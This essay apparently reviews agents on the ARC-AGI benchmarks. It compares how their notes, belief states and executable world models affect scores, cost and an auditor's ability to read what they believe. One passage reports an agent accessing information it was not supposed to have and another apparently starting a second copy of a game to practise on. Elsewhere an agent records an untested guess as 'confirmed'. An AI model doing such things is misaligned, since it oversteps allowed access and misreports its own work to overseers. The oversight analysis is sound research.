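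ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the pictures with games much like the one with the red tile. At each step, an agent gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) mentions an agent that took 1,008 actions to finish a level with a human baseline of 61. An agent that plays like this scores far below 100 per cent.

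The score counts only actions in the game and, as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes, leaves out reasoning and running code. This favours an agent with an executable world model, which can rehearse a plan many times in its own program before performing it once in the game. The score therefore omits the main drawback of explicit hypotheses, which is the computation needed to write, test and repair them.

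### Many candidate programs and no network

AlexNot, Case and Danger's system, solves the picture puzzles without any neural network. It looks for programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, favoring simple programs that make few errors. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the better candidates and keeps the improvements, and hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. It ends with a best answer and an approximate Bayesian distribution over answers. Among the systems tried on these puzzles, it is one of the closest to the tile agent's table. Case and Danger describe its reasoning as entirely readable. The labels are less of a problem than usual because people wrote the vocabulary.

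AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. That was on a par with the three best entries in the 2025 competition on the private set, where the top score was 24 per cent (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). AlexNot was also more than 5,000 times cheaper. It cost $0.000035 a puzzle, so all 240 hidden puzzles in the competition would cost less than one cent.

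A year later the comparison looks very different. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 per cent on the private set (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Set of puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public evaluation set |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 24.03% | Private set |
| AlexNot combined with the 2025 winner's network | 31.53% | Competition leaderboard |
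| A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | 35.69% | Public leaderboard |
| Winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% | Private set |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small gaps mean little, but the 78-point gap between AlexNot and the 2026 winner is too large for the choice of puzzles to explain. The model with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, also did much better than AlexNot alone.

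AlexNot still shows that a readable search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles at almost no cost. Case and Danger present it as a proof of concept and argue for combining symbolic search with neural networks rather than returning to purely symbolic AI. They combined the two themselves by adding AlexNot to the previous year's winning network.

### Language models that keep hypothesis files

In the games, the best-documented combination is an agent by Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*. A language model runs the agent, which keeps three linked records:

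1. *Notes in ordinary language* describe the objects, the suspected rules and the possible goals. They can hold a half-formed idea, such as that a certain colour may affect how some object behaves, and they can hold several rival explanations.
2. *A Bayesian belief state* counts what happened each time the agent tried a particular action on a particular type of object in particular circumstances.
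3. *A Python program* predicts the next state and the reward. It holds one version of the rules at a time. The system replays its recorded history through the program and has the language model repair any mismatch, and a planner searches the program for a route to a reward.

The agent uses its belief state to decide where to experiment. Suppose it has stepped on red tiles six times, and a door opened four times and stayed shut twice. These games involve no chance, so the same action in the same circumstances always has the same effect. Mixed results mean that the record is missing a relevant condition. If the door opened every time a lamp was on and never when the lamp was off, splitting the results by the state of the lamp explains all six.

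The system then gives each group of results a priority for further testing:

priority = 1 − (count of the most common effect) ÷ (1 + number of trials)

| State of the lamp | Trials | Most common effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | 4 | Door opens, 4 times | 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 |
| Dark | 2 | Door stays shut, 2 times | 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Flashing | 0 | None yet | 1 − 0/1 = 1 |

By this formula, the agent should next try the tile while the lamp is flashing. An auditor could read the table and see which of the agent's beliefs rest on two trials. However, the numbers are priorities for testing, not probabilities of rival theories of the game. The method also works only if the game involves no chance. If the door really opened 60 per cent of the time, as under the original switch rule, the agent would keep looking for a hidden cause that doesn't exist.

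With GPT-5.5, OPINE-World scored 84.3 per cent on the 25 public games and completed 21 of them. Courtis and colleagues compare this with 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone. Most of that gain probably doesn't come from Bayesian beliefs, because Rodionov's simpler agent, which used the same model with code, files and plain written notes, scored 58.9 per cent on the same games.

Removing the belief state shows more clearly what it adds. When Courtis and colleagues did this with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, the score fell from 78.4 to 58.2 and the number of completed games fell from 20 to 12. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system found 920 distinct effects and the reduced one found 449. Both versions wrote programs that covered nearly every effect they had seen, but the reduced version failed because it repeated familiar actions and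 never encountered some of the mechanics it needed. In one game it completed no levels, while the full system completed seven. The explicit record of uncertainty improved the agent's play because the agent used it to decide what evidence to look for. Among these systems, this is the clearest case of the same record being useful to both the agent and the auditor.

The notes in ordinary language helped too. In a smaller test on five games, the agent without persistent notes needed more actions, more rounds of programming and more text per completed level, and it scored lower. Comments in the code recovered part of the loss. The notes preserved the observations behind each hypothesis, the explanations the agent had given up, and the questions it hadn't settled, so the language model could revise a rule without reconstructing why it was there. An overseer checking the evidence for a belief would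 look for the same information.

Forcing the program into a tidy structure hurt its performance in the one game Courtis and colleagues used to test this. One version had to define the rules for each type of object separately, which sounds easy to read. It made the worst predictions on unseen events because many effects involved several objects at once. Early mistakes in sorting objects into types were also very hard to repair.

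A more practical example comes from the 2026 competition, whose entrants had to run their agents on limited hardware with no internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts. The files remain available after earlier text no longer fits in what the model can read at once. Nobody retrains the model on the test games, so everything the agent learns about a game is either in its files or in the text the model can currently read. The agent scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. For the picture puzzles, a system in which separate agents write and test programs scored 87.22.

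Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices in design and training, so they aren't due to the files alone. An auditor could use the files to see which ideas the agent had rejected, which few of the earlier designs record. But the files contain no confidence weights, so the auditor couldn't see how strongly the agent believed the remaining ideas.

The label "confirmed" is not always reliable either. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that saw a bar on the screen and inferred that it had a limited number of moves. It listed this guess under "confirmed mechanics" and treated it as true from then on. *Guessing Without Momentum: A Language Model States the Rules but Skips the Test* (2026), which studies a compressed version of the model that Frieder used, points out that an agent can complete a level while several explanations of it remain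 open. Testing them takes computation, and every exploratory action lowers the score, so the benchmark partly rewards an agent for moving on too soon.

### Does it help to turn the notes into a program?

OPINE-World and its competitors differ in so many ways that their scores can't show which kind of record helps. Rodionov ran a more controlled experiment between 25 June and 15 July 2026. His earlier agent had combined an executable world model with two other mechanisms, and he wanted to know which of them mattered. He built four versions that differed only in their instructions and in the files they started with:

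- The *text* version had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The *program* version also had to keep an executable world model and planning code, in any form it liked.
- The *simplified* version also received regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The *checked* version also received a fixed layout for its program, and tools that replayed every recorded attempt through it. At each step, the predicted screen had to match the recorded one in every cell.

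All four versions could write and run code at any time, so the experiment tested whether requiring a lasting, executable hypothesis helps, not whether code is useful. Rodionov ran each version on the 25 public games with two OpenAI models, at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the scores, with the computing cost relative to the text version in brackets.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Checked |
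|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (1.0) | 33.54 (0.8) | 30.60 (1.6) | 39.16 (1.8) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (1.0) | 44.72 (1.1) | 53.10 (1.8) | 53.72 (2.1) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (1.0) | 51.16 (0.9) | 58.35 (2.2) | 65.64 (3.2) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (1.0) | 69.70 (1.1) | 73.09 (2.4) | 74.78 (3.3) |

Requiring a program changed the score by −0.6, +4.1, −7.7 and −2.8 points in the four settings. It lowered the better model's score at both levels of effort, perhaps because writing a simulator took effort away from playing the game. Prompts to simplify then helped in three of the four settings but hurt the weakest agent, which may not have had a theory stable enough to simplify.

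The checked version scored highest every time, beating the simplified one by 0.6 to 8.6 points. This fits the earlier argument for testing each hypothesis on its own. An agent that has only written "the door opens when I step on the tile" can overlook a recording in which the door stayed shut, whereas a replay would reveal the mismatch. But a replay covers only what has already happened, so both the switch rule and the trap rule would pass. The checked version also gained a fixed layout and ready-made tools along with the replays, so it is impossible to tell how much the replays contributed.

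Changing the model affected the score more than changing the record did. The average score across the four versions was 34.4 with the weakest combination of model and effort and 72.5 with the strongest. The largest gap between two versions in the same setting was 14.5 points.

Each agent played each of the 25 games only once, so a single game can move the average by up to 4 points. In one game, the checked version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8, while the text version scored 90.6. Rodionov attributes the low score to tunnel vision in that run, since the checked version did much better on the same game in other settings. If it had matched the text version on that game, its overall lead would have been 5.7 points instead of 2.3. Three of the four differences between the text and program versions are no larger than about 4 points, so they could easily be due to chance.

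Rodionov then compared updated text and checked versions running on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the checked version scored 99.0 and the text version 92.3, but the checked version cost 2.8 times as much. At maximum effort, the scores were 98.8 and 96.0, and the checked version cost 3.4 times as much. Both versions completed all 183 levels at maximum effort, and the text version used 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov concludes that, for this model at maximum effort, none of the three mechanisms was necessary to complete the public games efficiently.

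The scores had almost reached the maximum, so this result doesn't prove that explicit models stop helping as networks improve. At maximum effort, the text version left only 4 points to gain, and the checked version gained 2.8 of them. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the checked version had gained 2.3 of a possible 27.5 points. Harder games would be needed to tell whether the advantage was really shrinking.

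The experiment also lacks the most interesting comparison for an audit, which is with a version that kept no record at all. Even the text version had to maintain a description of the game that an overseer could read. Rodionov's results therefore show how turning notes into a tested program affects performance, but not how keeping notes affects it. The instructions didn't require any version to run its actions through its world model before playing them, so an auditor would have to test separately whether the actions depended on the records.

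### How far to trust scores on public games

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, lists several agents with explicit, tested hypotheses and near-perfect scores on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public games for $2,986. Retrodict, which requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes real actions based on it, scored 99.9 per cent for $654. Rodionov's agent scored 99.0 per cent for $400.

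These figures do not settle the question of performance, because they come from public games that may be familiar to the systems. According to Rodionov, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 chose the 25 public games as an easier demonstration set and keep other games hidden for claims about general ability. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, without special software around it, scored 13.33 per cent on the public games and 7.78 per cent on the semi-private ones.

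OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games came out, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of the games. Rodionov removed the names of the benchmark and the games from everything his agents could see and blocked web search, but a model might still recognize a game by its appearance. In earlier experiments, he had found one clear case of an agent accessing information it wasn't supposed to have, and one in which an agent had apparently started a second copy of a game to practise on.

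A belief record could help detect this. If an agent's notes contain the correct rule for an object it has never touched, an auditor has reason to suspect that the rule came from training. But the agent could also have guessed the rule from similar games, so the auditor would need to check how often it records correct rules before touching the objects.

Some teams also choose which runs to count. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, writes each game's rules as a program and reached 99 per cent on the public games. They first ran every game with Claude Opus 4.8, then reran any game with a score below 80 using the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. An agent that is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on every game has a true average of 80. If its makers rerun each 60 once and keep the higher score, the average rises to 90 even though the agent hasn't improved.

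The hidden games are a much harder test because, according to ARC Prize, nobody can memorize them. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 per cent. This is well below the public scores, although the competition's hardware limits also explain some of the gap.

### Readable notes or hidden reasoning

ARC Prize tests commercial models in two set-ups, which leave different records of a model's beliefs. In the *standard* set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the second, software called a *provider adapter* also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives the model's best scores on the semi-private games as 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the adapter.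 Faisal reports figures for newer models from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard set-up, with notes | Provider adapter, with hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

Using notes also cost more than using the adapter. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,100 with notes and 98.6 per cent for about $17,300 with the adapter. The gaps in score and cost were both wider at medium effort, where it scored 38.6 per cent for $48,100 with notes and 98.4 per cent for $19,300 with the adapter. A model that loses its earlier conclusions takes more actions, and each action requires another paid request.

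This is the same pattern as in ABBEL, where language models that had to act on their written beliefs did worse than models with their full history. It doesn't prove that readable records are inherently worse, since the adapter preserves far more information than the notes do. A fair test would give a model an equally complete record in plain language. A prize-winning paper in the 2026 competition, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, comes close to this. According to Faisal, their method gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did, and lets the model search that history with code. An auditor could read the history too, but it would contain only the evidence for the model's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves.

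Scores for models that keep notes have risen quickly. The best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51 per cent in March 2026 to 7.78 per cent in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 81.2 per cent in the standard set-up. This shows that models can get better at writing down what matters.

These systems do not always write for human readers. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and tracking the state of the game in its own shorthand. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement, in which one of the model's notes begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". According to ARC Prize, this records the current level and which way a hub is facing. Someone who had watched the game could work that out, but an overseer with thousands of such notes would need a key to the shorthand and would have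 to check that the key stayed the same.

Gary Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates them. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this ability is, and regrets that so little is known about how the system works. For an audit, not knowing how the system works matters more. If the model produces symbolic notes only when they are useful and the rest of its reasoning is hidden, the notes may be accurate but omit most of what it believes.

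### Outside the puzzles

Systems with readable hypotheses have done best where people had already worked out a good vocabulary, such as AutoGP's named kinds of curve or the physics of seismic waves in NET-VISA. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to look for differential equations, which state how fast a quantity changes, and recovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy measurements. A known equation is easier to check than a new one, and also easier to find, because the designers can make sure that the right symbols are available.

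In richer settings, a system can have a correct, readable world model and still be unable to plan with it. Code World Models, like WorldCoder, use a language model to write and repair a Python model of an environment. They choose actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The number of sequences grows very fast with their length. When Courtis and colleagues ran WorldCoder on a set of small grid games, its planner failed to solve one of them, which required unlocking a door and picking up an object, within 24 hours of computing time. OPINE-World mastered the same game because its language model also wrote shortcuts for the planner.

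Robots, hospitals and markets add noise, continuous quantities and much longer histories. Courtis and colleagues say that OPINE-World would need significant extensions to handle chance or continuous quantities. Rodionov warns that the benefits and drawbacks he measured may differ in longer, noisier or less structured environments. A replay check that demands an exact match in every cell would fail on video from a real camera, so its designers would have to decide how much error to allow, and an agent's wrong rule could pass if its errors stayed within that limit.

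### Will developers keep the records?

Developers will keep a record without pressure from overseers if it improves results enough to justify its cost. OPINE-World's table of untested effects does, since it raised the score by 20 points. Frieder's files probably do too, because an agent whose model can read only a limited amount of text needs somewhere to store what it has learned. The replay checks are harder to justify commercially. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, they raised the score by 2.8 points at 3.4 times the cost, which might be worthwhile for an agent that controls machinery but probably not for one that plays games.

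A written record is more likely to disappear if it exists only to make up for a poor memory. Once a provider can carry hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the model has less need to write anything down, and the adapter already gets higher scores for less money. Developers who still wanted readable notes for oversight would have to accept lower scores and pay more. For OpenAI's models, the gap in best scores has narrowed a little, from about 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

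The records that developers have kept to improve performance also contain less than an auditor would like. AlexNot keeps a weighted set of complete rival theories, but it is far behind the stronger agents on the puzzles. Those agents mostly keep one working theory, written as notes or as a program, sometimes with a list of rejected ideas. Maintaining a posterior over rival theories takes extra computing, and in a game without chance, a single well-chosen action often shows which theory is right. An agent has more reason to keep several weighted theories when the experiment is too risky, for example because stepping on a tile might drop it into a pit.
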